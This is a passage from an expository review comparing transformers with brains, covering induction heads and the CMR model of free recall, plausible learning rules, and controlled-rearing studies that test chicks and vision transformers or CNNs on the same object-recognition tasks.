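These are observations of real memory, which the circuit proposals mostly lack, but they are only indirect evidence for self-attention. Long before transformers existed, neuroscientists proposed that the hippocampus works as an index. Key-value memory is also very common. Gershman and colleagues review a proof that any linear layer trained by gradient descent is equivalent to a key-value memory, with its past inputs as keys and its past errors as values. Networks without self-attention have such layers too. Ellwood also notes that memory models usually compare one query with a largely fixed set of keys, whereas a transformer produces as many queries as keys and computes them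 all afresh for each input.

### Induction heads and free recall

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) found a more exact parallel between induction heads and a psychological model. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely to come next. If a prompt contains "light, cat, table, water" and then "cat" again, an induction head makes "table" more likely as the next word. These heads help language models with in-context learning, which is the ability to pick up patterns from a prompt without any change to their weights.

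People show a similar tendency in free recall, where they study a list and then recall the words in any order. After "cat", they are likely to recall a word that was near it on the list, and more likely to recall "table" than "light". The contextual maintenance and retrieval model (CMR) explains this with a mental context that drifts as each word arrives:

new context = ρ × old context + β × context linked to the current word

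A larger β makes the context change faster, and ρ keeps its overall size constant. The model associates each word with the context just before it, in both directions. Recalling "cat" brings back its old context, which updates the current context to resemble the one that came before "table".

Ji-An and colleagues showed that these two steps have the form of two attention heads without the softmax. In the first head, the current word is the query, earlier words are the keys, and their contexts are the values. In the second, the updated context is the query, earlier contexts are the keys, and the words are the values. This is close to one of the two known ways transformers can build an induction head.

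Ji-An and colleagues then fitted CMR to the attention patterns of 12 language models. For the strongest induction heads, the average error was between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with about 1 for a bell-shaped curve with the same number of adjustable settings. In most of the models they tested, disabling the 10% of heads that best fitted CMR harmed in-context learning more than disabling random heads did. They caution that some other property of those heads could be responsible.

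The parallel is between a transformer and a model of human behaviour, so it doesn't show that brain tissue uses attention heads. CMR also updates its context one word at a time, whereas a transformer can assign all its position codes at once. The shared forward bias may have different causes, because training to predict the next token rewards it directly, but people show it when they are free to recall words in any order.

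### Where would the matrices come from?

Even a complete account of how the brain computes attention would not explain where the query, key and value matrices come from. Kozachkov and colleagues took the matrices for their tests from trained transformers. The Hebbian plasticity in their circuit stores the current sentence and leaves those matrices unchanged. Ellwood likewise describes rapid synaptic strengthening as computation rather than learning, and says the problem of training such a network remains unsolved.

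Transformers learn their matrices by backpropagation, which needs information that a synapse doesn't seem to have. Suppose one neuron excites an output with strength 3, another inhibits it with strength −1, and the output is 2 too low. Backpropagation multiplies the error by each strength, giving the first neuron a signal of 6 to increase its activity and the second a signal of −2 to decrease it. The synapses coming into those neurons need these signals, but the signals depend on the strengths 3 and −1, which belong to synapses further along. Since synapses mainly transmit in one direction, the brain would need a second set of connections to carry the errors back, and their strengths would have to keep matching those of the first set as both changed. The error signals would also have to avoid disrupting the activity they are meant to correct.

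Attention adds another complication. A small change in the score for token i changes the output at the rate

weightᵢ × (vᵢ − output)

In "the cat slept", raising the score for "slept" increases the first entry of the output at a rate of 0.24 × (10 − 3.3) = 1.6. Raising the score for "cat" changes it at a rate of 0.67 × (0 − 3.3) = −2.2. The right change to one score therefore depends on the values of all the other tokens, because they help determine the output, which is 3.3 here.

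König and Negrello write that the brain has no known mechanism for global backpropagation, and propose local learning rules instead. The cortex could learn which content to represent through ordinary Hebbian plasticity. Their proposal for aligning queries with keys relies on large pyramidal neurons in layer 5, which receive feedback at the far end of their dendrites. When that feedback coincides with activity near the cell body, the neuron fires a burst, which could strengthen the synapses that helped produce it. They point out that horizontal connections in V1 tend to link neurons whose preferred orientations often appear together in natural videos. This suggests that experience shapes the connections, but simple Hebbian learning could produce the same pattern in a brain without attention.

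In *Self-supervised predictive learning accounts for cortical layer-specificity*, Nejad, Anastasiades and colleagues propose that the upper layers of the cortex predict the next sensory input. Layer 5 receives a representation of the actual input, and the difference between the prediction and the actual input drives learning. This learning is self-supervised, and the error arises within the same patch of cortex.

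Another rule, which Tyulmankov and colleagues proposed and Gershman and colleagues review, stores a key by changing each synapse in proportion to

μγ(x − K)

where x is the input and K is the current strength. The signal μ is broadcast widely, perhaps by dopamine or acetylcholine, and γ selects one storage slot. When both equal 1, a synapse with K = 2 and an input of 5 moves towards 5. Everything the rule needs is either present at the synapse or broadcast to it. But the rule stores inputs as they are, so it doesn't learn which features of an input would make the best key, as a transformer's key matrix does.

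The brain may not need to learn its keys. Gershman and colleagues describe a model of the hippocampus called Vector-HaSH, which has fixed, random keys and uses Hebbian learning to attach content to them. They report that it outperforms a flexible network trained to reconstruct its inputs.

Kozachkov and colleagues suggest that training a large transformer is more like evolution than like one person's learning. The review *Brain-AI convergence* lists learning from prediction errors as one parallel between transformers and the neocortex, but this is a similarity in objective rather than in learning rule.

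Pandey and colleagues trained their retinal-wave models with Adam, a form of gradient descent, so their results don't test whether the brain changes its connections by a similar rule. Researchers have also compared newborn chicks with a model that learns without backpropagation.

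## Raising chicks and models in the same environment

An animal and a network may differ in ability because of their experience rather than how they learn. A ViT may have trained on a billion photographs from the internet, while the monkey in the comparison grew up in a laboratory. To compare how they learn, researchers have to match their experience from the beginning and then give both the same test.

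Controlled rearing means raising an animal so that the experimenter determines everything relevant that it sees from birth or hatching. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* (Wood and Wood, 2015) explains why few species are suitable. Nobody could ethically raise human infants this way. Newborn monkeys, rodents and pigeons need a caregiver, which is itself an object that the newborn sees from many angles. That exposure matters because as little as an hour in an altered visual world can change how a monkey's neurons respond to objects.

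Chicks can explore and feed without a parent from the first day. They also imprint, becoming attached to an object they see soon after hatching and trying to stay near it. An experimenter can therefore find out which of two objects a chick recognises by recording where it spends its time, without training or rewarding it. After the critical period for imprinting ends, a chick can go through more than a hundred tests without much change in what it remembers.

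The drawback is that chicks are not mammals. Their brains arrange neurons in clusters, whereas the mammalian cortex has layers. Wood and Wood argue that the cell types and connections are similar enough for chicks to inform research on human vision, but the behavioural evidence in these studies comes only from birds.

### One object for a week

In *Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations*, Wood (2013) hatched chicks in darkness and moved each one to its own white chamber, where two facing walls were screens. For the first week, the only object in the chamber was a virtual object on one screen. It rocked back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. Each chick saw one of two objects, from either the front or the side, which made four rearing conditions.

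In the second week, each chick had a 20-minute test every hour. One screen showed the imprinted object from one of 12 viewpoint ranges, 11 of them new to the chick. The other screen showed an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time near its imprinted object. Each viewpoint range came up 14 times, so a chick could complete up to 168 trials.

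The unfamiliar object always appeared from the angle at which the chick had seen its own object. On most trials, the unfamiliar object was therefore closer, pixel by pixel, to what the chick had seen all week than its own object was, so a chick that only matched images would have gone to the wrong screen.

The later comparisons with networks use data from 35 of these chicks. *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Lee, Gujarathi and Wood, 2021) reports that the chicks scored 79% correct when their object was shown from the familiar view and 69% when it was shown from new ones, both well above the 50% expected from guessing. Wood concluded in 2013 that the machinery for recognising objects from new angles is "an inherent feature of the newborn brain".

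### Copying the chamber

Wood's conclusion would not follow if a network with no built-in knowledge of objects could learn the same skill from the same views. To test whether one could, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) built a digital twin of the chamber in a video-game engine for *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*. This virtual copy had the same proportions and showed the same objects on its screens, so it gave a model the views available to the chicks.

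A virtual agent then moved around the chamber with a camera on its head. It picked a random spot, moved there while looking at the object, turned its head 30 degrees each way around three axes, and picked another spot. The researchers recorded 80,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels in each of the four rearing conditions. Each network learned from only one condition. They trained 12 networks of each design, three per condition, each with different random starting weights.

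The chicks and the networks thus saw different images, even though they shared a chamber. The agent never saw its own wings or feet, and it kept the object in view whenever it crossed the chamber, which a chick might not do. Its path also didn't depend on what it had seen, while a chick chooses where to go and what to look at. Pandey and colleagues suggest that future studies could link the virtual camera to the recorded head movements of a real chick.

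After training, the researchers froze each network, much as the end of the critical period is thought to fix a chick's memory of its object. They then recorded the agent's views of the test objects and trained a linear probe to tell the two objects apart. In the standard version, they trained the probe on 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges and tested it on the remaining one. In a harder version, they trained it on one range and tested it on the other 11.

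### Time as the teacher

ViT-CoT learns by giving similar vectors to frames that are close together in time. For each frame, Pandey and colleagues define its loss as

loss = −ln [ (exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ)) / Σ exp(sₖ/τ) ]

where s₁ and s₂ measure how similar the frame's vector is to those of the next two frames. The sum at the bottom covers all the other frames in the batch, including those two. The number τ, called the temperature, controls how much differences in similarity matter. With a temperature of 0.5, invented similarities and only four other frames, the calculation looks like this:

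| Other frame | Similarity | Divided by 0.5 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next frame | 0.9 | 1.8 | 6.05 |
| Frame after that | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.95 |
| Distant frame | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.22 |
| Another distant frame | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.67 |

The first two exponentials add up to 11.00 and all four to 12.89, so the loss is −ln(11.00 / 12.89), or about 0.16. If all four similarities were equal, the loss would be 0.69. At a temperature of 0.1, the similarities in the table would give a loss of almost zero, so the network would learn little more from these frames.

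The chamber contains only one object, so the distant frames show the same object as the neighbouring ones. The loss therefore never requires the network to separate two objects, and it doesn't reward giving every view of one object the same vector. If anything, it rewards encoding what differs between moments, such as the agent's position.

In these studies, a network counts as "view-invariant" if a probe can identify the object from views that were not in the probe's training data. The network's features can still vary with viewpoint. When Pandey and colleagues plotted the features of one of their CNNs, which had learned from single images, the features varied systematically with the object's viewpoint, distance and position as well as its identity.

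### What the networks learned

Pandey and colleagues reported in 2023 that ViTs trained on images from a virtual chamber could solve the chicks' recognition task. The 2024 study tested four sizes of ViT-CoT, ranging from one attention head and one layer to nine of each. The largest had 59.4 million adjustable weights, about ten times as many as the smallest. Before training, all four sizes scored about the same. After training on 80,000 images, every size performed above chance in every rearing condition and matched or beat the chicks. At least with the labelled probe, the bigger transformers showed no sign of needing more than 80,000 images to succeed.

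CNNs also succeeded. In the 2024 study, they did moderately better than ViTs with the same temporal objective. The researchers suggest that the CNNs' built-in assumptions about space helped. If so, the transformer is the more interesting case for a theory of learning, because it starts with fewer such assumptions.

How much a network gained from extra images depended on its training objective. The 2024 study trained a ten-layer CNN on between 0 and 80,000 images using SimCLR, which trains a network to produce similar vectors for altered copies of the same image. The CNN's accuracy rose until about 20,000 images and then levelled off. An autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct images, gained nothing from more images.

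The comparison with chicks is less impressive once untrained networks are included. These are the scores that Pandey and colleagues report for three CNNs:

| Network | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, temporal objective | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers, SimCLR | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers, SimCLR | 76.1% | 80.3% |

The 34-layer network scored 76.1% with random weights, higher than the chicks' 69% on new views. Reaching "chick level" with a labelled probe therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything. The improvement over the untrained network is more informative. The four-layer CNN started close to chance and gained almost 25 percentage points, so it clearly learned something useful from the views in the chamber. ViT-CoT also improved substantially at every size.

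Another experiment in the 2024 study raises a doubt about what the probe measures. The researchers trained the same kinds of network on video from cameras that graduate students wore on their heads during ordinary activities. These networks had never seen the chamber or its two objects, but they did about as well on the chick test as the networks reared in the chamber. Three of the four sizes of ViT-CoT did somewhat better when trained on the students' video, while the smallest did worse.

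Pandey and colleagues conclude that a bare room with one object offers enough structure for learning, which seems right. But the chicks had to recognise their imprinted object from memory, while the probe learned what the two objects looked like after the network's own training had ended. A network could therefore pick out the object without having seen it during that training. A high probe score shows that a network has features suited to recognising objects in general, but not that it retained information about the particular object in its training environment.

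### Taking away the labels

The probe also trains on 11,000 labelled images of both objects, in most cases from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges. A chick gets no labels and has seen only one object from one range when testing begins.

Training the probe on a single range narrows this gap. The CNNs' scores fell but stayed well above chance, so the useful information was fairly easy to extract. However, the probe still had labels for both objects.

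Pandey and colleagues therefore devised a test with no labels. They attached a decoder to each frozen network and trained it to reconstruct the images from the rearing phase. Then they measured its reconstruction error on the test images. If the network recognizes the imprinted object from a new angle, the error should be smaller for that object than for the other one. This resembles the chick's choice, since a chick approaches whichever object better fits its memory.

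The CNN with the temporal objective passed this test, and so did the ViT-CoT models with one, three and six layers. The nine-layer model did not (p = 0.15).

The models that passed had a real but slight preference for the imprinted object. Their p-values were extremely small partly because there were so many test images, which the reported statistics suggest numbered about 2,400 for each object. If so, and if the errors were roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen image of the imprinted object would have had the smaller error only about 55% to 57% of the time.

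The largest model's failure may also be less clear-cut. The researchers used Welch's t-test, which has fewer degrees of freedom when one group varies much more than the other. This model had 2,399 degrees of freedom, about half as many as the others, as expected when nearly all the variation comes from one group. A few images with enormous reconstruction errors could have hidden a difference between the groups. The model may also not have learned to recognise the object in this sense. Either way, we can't say that ViTs of every size pass the test most similar to the one the chicks took.

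Making the model act is a more demanding way to remove the labels. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) let 312 artificial agents move freely in virtual chambers. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for encountering novel input but not for choosing an object. The researchers then scored where the agents spent their time, the same way they had scored the chicks.

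| | Chicks | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time near the imprinted object when the other screen was blank | 88% | 59% |
| Individuals that imprinted | 100% | 37% |
| Individuals that recognised the object across new views | 87% | 5% |

Another 21% of the agents tended to prefer the unfamiliar object, which usually looked more like the images they had seen during rearing. Although the agents had the same design and lived in the same chamber, they differed from one another far more than the chicks did.

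The agents used small two-layer CNNs, so this result is not evidence against transformers. It also doesn't show that the agents' vision was to blame. Rewards for novelty may work against imprinting, which draws a chick towards what it already knows. Pak and colleagues note that similar CNNs can learn suitable features in these chambers, as direct tests of the features show. The difficulty may lie in turning features into a stable preference. Direct tests skip that step because a probe trained on labels makes the decision.

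The Indiana group has continued to work with agents that have bodies. Samantha Wood (2026) reports that perceptual and cognitive abilities can emerge when flexible, general-purpose networks control structured bodies. On that view, a passively trained ViT models only one part of a newborn animal.

### Do they find the same views difficult?

Two learners could reach the same average score in different ways, so Pandey and colleagues compared scores across the 12 viewpoint ranges. If chicks and models rely on similar features, the same views should be hard for both.

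When the researchers split the chicks into two random groups, the groups' scores across the viewpoints agreed closely, with an average reliability of 0.84. The researchers then correlated each model's 12 scores with the chicks' average scores and compared this with how well individual chicks matched that average. Every model with the temporal objective matched the chicks' average scores at least as well as the average chick did, except the ViT-CoT with one attention head.

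The result supports the idea that learning from temporal sequences can produce chick-like errors. It gives no reason to prefer transformers as an account of how chicks learn, because the models that passed included CNNs.

The standard was also fairly lenient. An individual chick's scores are noisy because they come from at most 14 trials per viewpoint range, while a model can be tested on thousands of images. A model can therefore match the group average better than most chicks do and still miss part of the chicks' pattern. The correlation used only 12 viewpoint ranges, and some may be hard for almost any visual system, for instance because they hide the object's most distinctive parts. It would help to know how well untrained networks match the same pattern. Pandey and colleagues say they don't know how far the chicks and models use equivalent algorithms.

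### A network with local errors

Most of these networks learned by backpropagation, which is hard to reconcile with what neuroscientists know about synapses. To test whether the results depend on backpropagation, Pandey and colleagues also trained with GreedyInfoMax, a method from *Putting An End to End-to-End* (Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling, 2019).

GreedyInfoMax divides a network into stacked modules. Each module passes its output up to the next, but no error signal travels back down between modules. Each module is trained with its own contrastive loss, which rewards features that distinguish related parts of the input from unrelated ones. In the original study, a network with three modules scored 81.9% on a ten-way image test, compared with 80.5% for a similar method that used backpropagation throughout.

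In the digital twin, Pandey and colleagues trained GreedyInfoMax networks with 10, 34 and 50 layers on 80,000 images. All three did much better than their untrained versions and matched the chicks, even when the probe was trained on a single viewpoint range.

The experiment shows that a network can learn this task without sending errors through its entire depth. Each module was a block of several layers, and backpropagation still adjusted the weights inside it, so Pandey and colleagues go too far when they describe this as learning without backpropagation. Löwe and colleagues describe their method more precisely, as removing end-to-end backpropagation.

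Harder tasks may require those long-range errors. *LoCo* (2020) reports that the same scheme significantly reduced performance when applied to SimCLR, and proposes a modified version to make up the difference. The chick study also used a CNN for GreedyInfoMax, so its result doesn't show that a transformer could learn the task without long-range errors.

Networks trained with global errors and networks trained with local errors both matched the chicks, so we can't infer from this match which learning rule, if either, a chick's brain uses.

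### Are transformers more data-hungry than chicks?

In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), Pandey and colleagues concluded that they are not. Their 2024 paper adds a comparison between the number of images a model trained on and the number a chick receives.

The chick's number comes from a theory that the brain makes a prediction and learns from its error about every 100 milliseconds. If each interval counts as one image, a chick takes in 36,000 images per waking hour. If it sleeps half the time, it takes in about 430,000 on its first day and 3 million in its first week. The 80,000 images in the digital twin therefore amount to about four hours of a chick's life, including sleep. Lee and colleagues made the same argument for CNNs in 2021, but their figure of 864,000 images a day did not allow for sleep.

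However, the networks saw each image many times. ViT-CoT went through its 80,000 images 100 times, for a total of 8 million presentations.

| Learner | Different images | Total presentations |
|---|---|---|
| Chick, first day | About 430,000 | About 430,000 |
| Chick, first week | About 3 million | About 3 million |
| ViT-CoT | 80,000 | 8 million |
| Linear probe | 11,000, all labelled | 1.1 million |

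ViT-CoT received over two and a half times as many image presentations as a chick does in a week, or the equivalent of about 18 days. But the number of different images it received was less than a fifth of what a chick sees on its first day. ViT-CoT also processed images in batches of 128 and adjusted its weights once per batch, so it made about 62,500 adjustments. Under the theory behind the estimate, a chick would have had 3 million opportunities to learn in that week.

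None of these counts is obviously the right one. Many of a chick's images must be nearly identical, especially when it stands still in front of a screen. The estimate also leaves out any learning that occurs when a brain replays earlier experience. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that there is no established way to compare numbers of training images between animals and networks, and they call their own comparison rough.

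A more basic problem with the argument is that the 3 million images are what a chick had available, which may be more than it needed. Wood gave the chicks a week with the object so that the critical period would end before testing, but they might have learned to recognise it in a day or an hour. To compare how much data chicks and models need, researchers would have to shorten the experience of both and see whose performance fell first. They have varied the number of images for the models, but this experiment gave every chick the full week.

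A follow-up by Wood and Wood reduced the variety of the chicks' experience but not its length. The original display showed the object moving smoothly through 72 images. In the follow-up, ten chicks saw only three images, which covered 30 degrees and changed abruptly once a second. They still preferred their imprinted object on 59% of trials across 27 viewpoint ranges. The chicks could create new views by moving, so their eyes received far more than three images. Even so, rearing ViT-CoT on the same three images would be a harder test of its efficiency than the one it has passed.

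The studies show that a ViT can learn something useful about objects without millions of varied photographs. The belief that it needs them came largely from benchmarks such as ImageNet. Telling two objects apart in a white room is much easier, so a ViT can succeed at it with 80,000 images and still fall behind a CNN on ImageNet.

### Learnable does not mean learned

Based on these results, Pandey and colleagues withdrew Wood's original conclusion. They now argue that newborn brains contain generic machinery for learning from what they see over time, and that there is no need to assume innate features for recognising objects from any angle.

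The second half of that argument is sound, because if a network that starts near chance can learn suitable features from the chamber, the chicks' success alone doesn't prove that they hatched with those features. But a skill that an animal could learn from its surroundings may still be innate. The simulations show only what information the chamber contains, so we need experiments on chicks to find out whether they use it.

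In at least one case, chicks' expectations seem not to match their visual experience. *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence* describes a test of whether chicks expect an object to still exist when it is out of sight. They behaved as if hidden objects still existed, even after seeing thousands of events in which this was false and none in which it was true. A system that only fitted its visual input would presumably have learned the opposite.

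The group has since extended its comparisons to line drawings (*Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains*), shape (*Computational origins of shape perception*), and separating objects from backgrounds (*A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*).

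## Where chicks and models succeed and fail alike, and where they differ

CNNs and transformers can both learn to recognise an object from new angles in a virtual copy of a chick's chamber. Because such different networks succeed, their success is weak evidence that either learns as a chick does.

A match between a model and chicks is stronger evidence that they learn alike when other models would be less likely to match. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a network that learned as chicks do would have a 95% chance of learning to recognise an ordinary object, and any other good image network an 80% chance. A success then raises the odds of chick-like learning by a factor of 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2. Now suppose that chicks can't learn from some unusual kind of object, and that a chick-like network would fail there 90% of the time and other networks 20% of the time. A failure then raises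 the odds by a factor of 0.90 / 0.20, or 4.5.

A network's failure is informative only if the same network succeeds under ordinary conditions, because a badly trained network would fail under any conditions. A failure that the training method guaranteed is also uninformative.

### Slow and smooth motion

Wood and Wood (2024) summarise their earlier experiments on motion in *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*. Chicks reared with a fast-moving object formed a memory of it that was distorted in the direction of motion and failed to recognise it from new viewpoints or at new speeds. Chicks reared with an object that changed abruptly formed memories that were less specific to that object.

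Similar evidence comes from mammals. Giulio Matteucci and Davide Zoccolan reared newborn rats on films with shuffled frames. The rats' primary visual cortex developed fewer complex cells, which respond to an edge at any of several nearby positions.

ViTs also fail when researchers shuffle their training images. Pandey and colleagues found this with scrambled retinal waves, and they cite the chick and rat results as a sign of "common learning constraints".

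But the model's failure was close to inevitable. ViT-CoT's objective relies on neighbouring frames being more alike than distant ones, which is no longer true once the images are shuffled. Any architecture with this objective should fail, and the group's CNN also failed when they shuffled images from the virtual chamber. The chicks' visual input was also less disrupted than the model's, because the experimenters disrupted the motion of the object but the chicks' own movements still gave them smooth sequences of views.

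Speeding up the object for both chicks and ViT-CoT would be a better test, and ViT-CoT might not fail it. With faster rotation, each 300-millisecond window would contain more widely separated views, and the network would learn to treat those views alike. That might improve its recognition of the object from new angles, whereas chicks got worse.

### Chicks reared on line drawings

A line drawing keeps an object's edges but removes its colour, texture and shading. Human adults, chimpanzees and pigeons can recognise objects in line drawings, but the subjects in those studies had already had months or years of ordinary visual experience. Wood and Wood asked whether chicks could learn to recognise an object they had only ever seen as a line drawing.

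Three experiments each compared chicks reared with ordinary virtual objects to chicks reared with line drawings. The table shows how many chicks individually beat chance on the recognition trials.

| Experiment | What the chicks saw | Ordinary objects | Line drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One object turning through 60° | 11 of 11 | 4 of 12 |
| 2 | One object turning full circle | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
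| 3 | A sequence of four flat red shapes | 8 of 12 | 1 of 10 |

In the first experiment, the chicks reared on drawings did no better than chance as a group (p = 0.15), despite over 100 hours with the drawing. The six chicks reared with Object 2 reliably preferred it (p = 0.003), but the six reared with Object 1 leaned slightly towards the unfamiliar drawing, which was Object 2. Both groups may simply have liked Object 2 better, so the preference for it may not show recognition.

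The second experiment gave chicks six times as many views. At test, one screen showed the chick's own object turning around a new axis, and the other showed a new object turning around the familiar axis. Chicks reared with ordinary objects chose their own object, while those reared with drawings chose at random.

In both experiments, chicks spent less time near drawings than near ordinary objects during rearing, so their low scores could reflect weaker attachment rather than poor vision. The drawings also differed from the objects in colour and contrast. Wood and Wood reply that even the chicks that imprinted strongly on a drawing did badly at test.

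The third experiment is more convincing because it removed both problems. One group of chicks saw shapes with surfaces and the other saw shapes without them, all in the same red, and the two groups imprinted equally strongly. Only the chicks reared on shapes with surfaces could tell familiar shapes from new ones.

The study has some weaknesses. The results for ordinary objects came from experiments the researchers had already published, so they probably did not rear the two groups side by side. They also acknowledge that a chick with no preference might still see the difference between two drawings but, for example, treat both as the same kind of thing.

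Wood and Wood do not know why surfaces matter. The brain may need them to develop neurons that respond well to edges and lines. Or shading, which shifts as an object turns, may help chicks learn the object's three-dimensional shape. The chamber's walls, floor and heaps of grain all had surfaces, so having surfaces in view was not enough.

### Networks reared on line drawings

Wood and Wood proposed their results as a target for computational models. A good model should learn to recognise objects when it trains on realistic objects that move slowly and smoothly, and should fail when it trains only on line drawings.

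Later that year, the group reported a model that met both requirements. *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains* is a short workshop paper presented as a poster at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The group trained ViTs and CNNs with the same temporal objective in virtual copies of the chambers. The ViTs learned from ordinary objects but not from line drawings, while the CNNs learned from both.

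This is the best evidence in the series for a similarity specific to transformers. The ViTs could learn under ordinary conditions, so their failure was selective. The CNNs' success shows that the drawings contained enough information to learn from and that the objective did not guarantee failure.

Still, ViTs and chicks may have failed for different reasons. A ViT has no built-in edge filters and must learn everything from its training images, but most patches of a line drawing are blank. It might succeed with more drawings or longer training, whereas the chicks still failed after a week. Researchers could test this by training ViTs on more and more drawings.

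The result also fits poorly with the group's broader theory. Pandey and colleagues argue that newborn visual systems already respond to edges and have receptive fields that grow from one layer to the next. CNNs have both properties before training, and they learned from the drawings. If chicks hatch with the same properties, it is puzzling that they, like ViTs, fail to learn from the drawings. The group believes that retinal waves produce this structure, so it could train a ViT first on simulated waves and then on line drawings. If that ViT learned from the drawings, it would no longer match the chicks.

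The 2026 paper cites this workshop study for its statement that transformers show the same successes and failures as chicks "across visual learning tasks". The study made a single comparison, between ordinary objects and line drawings.

### From colour to shape

The tests so far measured whether a network or chick could recognise an object it had already seen. In *Computational origins of shape perception* (December 2025), Pandey and colleagues studied how networks group objects that are new to them.

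The 16 test objects combined four shapes with four colours. A network's shape score is the average similarity between its vectors for objects of the same shape, and its colour score is the average for objects of the same colour. An untrained ViT with six layers had a shape score of 0.07 and a colour score of 0.90, so it grouped objects almost entirely by colour. After training on 80,000 images from a virtual chamber containing one rotating object, its shape score was 0.84 and its colour score was 0.06.

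The researchers then restricted what the virtual agent could see. In one condition, it stared at the object instead of turning its head at each new spot. In another, it still turned its head but teleported between 49 positions, so it saw nothing along the way. In two more, it teleported only along a single line, either toward and away from the object or from side to side.

In this table, each cell gives the shape score followed by the colour score.

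| Training views | ViT, 3 layers | ViT, 6 layers | ViT, 9 layers | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full exploration | 0.62, 0.12 | 0.84, 0.06 | 0.82, 0.03 | 0.97, 0.03 |
| No head movements | 0.55, 0.18 | 0.27, 0.23 | 0.19, 0.21 | 0.96, 0.03 |
| No journeys between positions | 0.44, 0.22 | 0.27, 0.23 | 0.18, 0.23 | 0.96, 0.02 |
| No side-to-side changes | 0.46, 0.23 | 0.23, 0.19 | 0.20, 0.25 | 0.94, 0.03 |
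| No changes in depth | 0.86, 0.06 | 0.24, 0.23 | 0.20, 0.22 | 0.97, 0.03 |
| Shuffled images | 0.18, 0.85 | 0.36, 0.48 | 0.21, 0.60 | 0.14, 0.84 |

Every restriction on movement removed the preference for shape in the two larger ViTs. These networks ended up with no clear preference for shape or colour, rather than going back to grouping by colour. Pandey and colleagues conclude that a ViT learns about shape from many varied views linked in time, and that these views can all be of one object.

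The results for the three-layer ViT are less clear. Its shape score stayed above its colour score in every condition except shuffling. But the researchers had trained only three networks of each size per condition, and its preference for shape was not significant even with full exploration (p = 0.08). When it did unexpectedly well without changes in depth, they trained ten more three-layer ViTs in that condition and ten more with full exploration. Nine of the ten with full exploration developed a preference for shape, compared with four of the ten without changes in depth. If the two conditions were equivalent, a gap at least that large would arise about 6% of the time.

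The CNN preferred shape in every condition except shuffling, so its built-in assumptions about space seem to make up for missing views. Pandey and colleagues suggest that the brain's basic learning algorithm is like a transformer's and builds a CNN-like structure before birth.

The chick experiments had no equivalent of the restrictions on movement. Researchers can't make a chick teleport, and they did not stop the chicks from turning their heads. The next table separates what the group tested in animals from what it tested only in networks with the temporal objective. A dash marks a condition these studies did not include.

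| Condition | Chicks | ViTs | CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary object | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Line drawings | Mostly failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Fast-moving object | Failed | – | – |
| Object that changes abruptly | Did worse | – | – |
| Shuffled images | – | Failed | Failed |
| Restricted movement | – | Mostly failed | Succeeded |

Only the first two rows compare chicks with networks. If chicks learn about shape the way ViTs do, chicks that see fewer kinds of view should do worse, but that remains a prediction.

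The shape study did not give chicks and networks the same test, even with one ordinary object. Wood had reared chicks with an object whose two faces differed in colour and shape, then tested whether they remembered which colour went with which shape, a task psychologists call the visual binding problem. An animal that ignored colour would fail this test, and the trained ViTs had become almost indifferent to colour. By contrast, Wood and Wood cite extensive evidence that colour is among the most distinctive features chicks learn when they imprint.

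### Where the preference for shape comes from

During training, Pandey and colleagues also randomly blurred, cropped or flipped some images, turned some grey, and changed the colours of others (colour jitter). To measure the effect of each alteration, they trained ViTs on video from people's head-mounted cameras, using one alteration at a time.

Without image alterations, the six-layer ViT grouped objects by colour, scoring 0.05 for shape and 0.92 for colour. Blurring, cropping and flipping made almost no difference. Colour jitter alone raised the shape score to 0.81 and lowered the colour score to 0.13. Greyscale alone had a similar effect, with scores of 0.79 for shape and 0.16 for colour.

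Colour jitter gives neighbouring frames different colours, but the objective still rewards the network for giving those frames similar vectors. This comes close to training the network directly to ignore colour. Varied views may be necessary for a ViT to develop a preference for shape, but they were not sufficient in these experiments.

The same tests also cast doubt on the paper's conclusion that small transformers cannot learn shape perception. A one-layer ViT failed when the researchers used all five alterations together, but with colour jitter alone it scored 0.84 for shape and 0.15 for colour, about as well as the larger ViTs.

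Animals do not learn from artificially recoloured images, so Pandey and colleagues looked for a natural substitute. About 95% of the light-sensitive cells in a human retina are rods, which do not distinguish colours. Cones, which distinguish colours, are densest at the centre of the retina. They therefore removed the colour from the head-camera video everywhere except a circle in the middle, and altered nothing else. ViTs with at least three layers preferred shape when the circle was small or absent, and colour when it was large.

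However, the six-layer ViT favoured shape over colour only when the circle was tiny. With a radius of 7.5 pixels in an image 320 pixels wide, the circle covered less than 0.2% of the picture, and the model scored 0.61 for shape and 0.35 for colour. Doubling the radius reversed the preference, to 0.26 for shape and 0.72 for colour, even though more than 99% of the picture was still grey.

A more realistic artificial retina worked with a larger coloured area. It blurred the edges of the image, enlarged the centre, and shifted the centre towards whatever was moving. With this retina, three-layer ViTs preferred shape for two sets of test objects. For the third set, the shapes from the chick study, the two scores were equal at 0.44.

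The explanation also fits people better than chicks, because chickens have more cones than rods and so don't see the world mostly in grey. A retina modelled on theirs would better test whether a chick's eye can replace colour jitter.

Pandey and colleagues note that their artificial retinas did not mature, whereas infants' visual sharpness and colour vision improve with age. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026), who are independent of the Indiana group, trained self-supervised models on object videos that progressed from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp. They studied how limited early vision might help a learner, but did not compare models with chicks.

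### Objects on new backgrounds

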